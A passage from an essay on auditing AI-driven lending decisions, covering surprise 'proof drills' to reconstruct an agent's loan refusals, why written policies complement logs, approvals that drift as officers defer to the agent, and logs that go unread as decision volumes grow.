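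The lender fails on the third part because its database has overwritten the file. Bouzoukas would treat this as a gap in the lender's controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. The lender assigns someone to fix the gap, starts saving a copy of every file the agent reads, and repeats the drill a month later. It has to use a newer refusal for the second drill because nobody can recover the old version of the woman's file.

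A single drill is enough to find a gap like this, because the gap affects every case. Rare gaps are easier to miss. If the lender can't reconstruct 5 per cent of its decisions, twelve monthly drills have only a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Twelve passes in a row would rule out only a failure rate above about 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The lender could also pass the drill and still be wrong about the applicant. A complete record shows an old debt as the agent read it, but not that the applicant has since paid it. The drill doesn't require a replay to test whether the debt affected the decision.

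A lender that chooses its own case can pick an easy one, so the examiner should draw the case at random from a list she can check, such as the refusal letters in the mail system. She should also check which decisions the lender treats as subject to the drill. Bouzoukas would apply the drill where a model's output changes a consequential step, which is a sensible limit. But if the lender decides which steps qualify, it has much the same discretion that employers have under Local Law 144.

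Bouzoukas bases the proposal on cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse for attacks to find weaknesses that written plans miss. Bouzoukas reports no trial of proof drills for AI, but they are cheap enough to try, and a lender that failed one would probably struggle to answer an applicant's complaint.

### What documents do that logs cannot

The examiner in that drill needed documents as well as logs. The log shows a score of 580 and a refusal, but not that 600 was the approved cut-off or that a file more than 30 days old breaks the lender's rules. Without a written standard, people can have a complete record of behaviour and still disagree about whether it was acceptable. Local Law 144 has this problem even when the audits are good. An impact ratio of 0.7 is evidence of what a tool did, but the law doesn't specify what an employer must do about it.

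Documents also assign duties. If the risk policy names a manager who must check that files are up to date, she can't later claim that the job belonged to the software company. If she signs a statement that she reviewed every refusal in March and the access log shows that she opened none, an investigator can hold her responsible for the false statement. Without the signed statement, the log would show only that nobody had opened the files.

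Many important choices happen before the agent runs, so no runtime log contains them. The lender may have considered giving the model applicants' postcodes and decided against it because postcodes can indicate race. It may have known that its test data included few freelancers and launched anyway. Only a record from the design stage would preserve these decisions and their reasons, and EU law requires providers to document some of them.

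Missing documents can be more informative than documents that exist. A lender with an excellent policy may ignore it, but a lender that can't produce any policy on outdated files almost certainly has no organised way of catching them. An inspector can discover that the policy is missing in an hour, before she spends weeks on logs.

Keeping documents accurate is harder. *Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) describes systems that keep their approval while their role changes. The lender might approve its agent to summarise files for loan officers, who then begin to accept its recommendations without reading the files. The approval would still be valid on paper, but it would describe a tool that assists officers when in practice the agent was making the decisions. Erpenbach defends approval procedures and audit trails as central to responsible use, and would add a regular check of what the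 system now does and who relies on it. For this check, the lender needs the approval to know what it agreed to, and the logs to see how often officers overrule the agent.

### Logs that nobody reads

An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and collect far more evidence than it examines, as OpenAI did when its record of the Medicare intrusion went unread for weeks.

Automation makes this more likely because, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* points out, it increases the number of decisions but not the number of reviewers. Suppose the lender has two reviewers who each read 25 refusals a day, or 12,500 a year together. If there are 20,000 refusals a year, they read 62.5 per cent of them. If the agent allows the lender to handle five times as many applications, they read only 12.5 per cent, even though the log is five times as large.

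Rules can add to the records that companies must keep. In October 2026, New York City proposed that companies with customer-service chatbots keep logs of every covered interaction for three years, according to WilmerHale. The logs could settle a dispute when a customer complains, but someone would have to search them to find a fault that customers don't notice. The proposal also calls for annual aggregate figures, which would at least make companies process the data once a year.

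A short program could pick out the refusals based on old files, and the reviewers could read those and a random sample of the rest, so the lender doesn't need people to read everything.

A monthly form marked "logs reviewed" is itself a compliance document. The lender could check it by adding an invented refusal with a two-year-old file to a reviewer's list and seeing whether she reports it.
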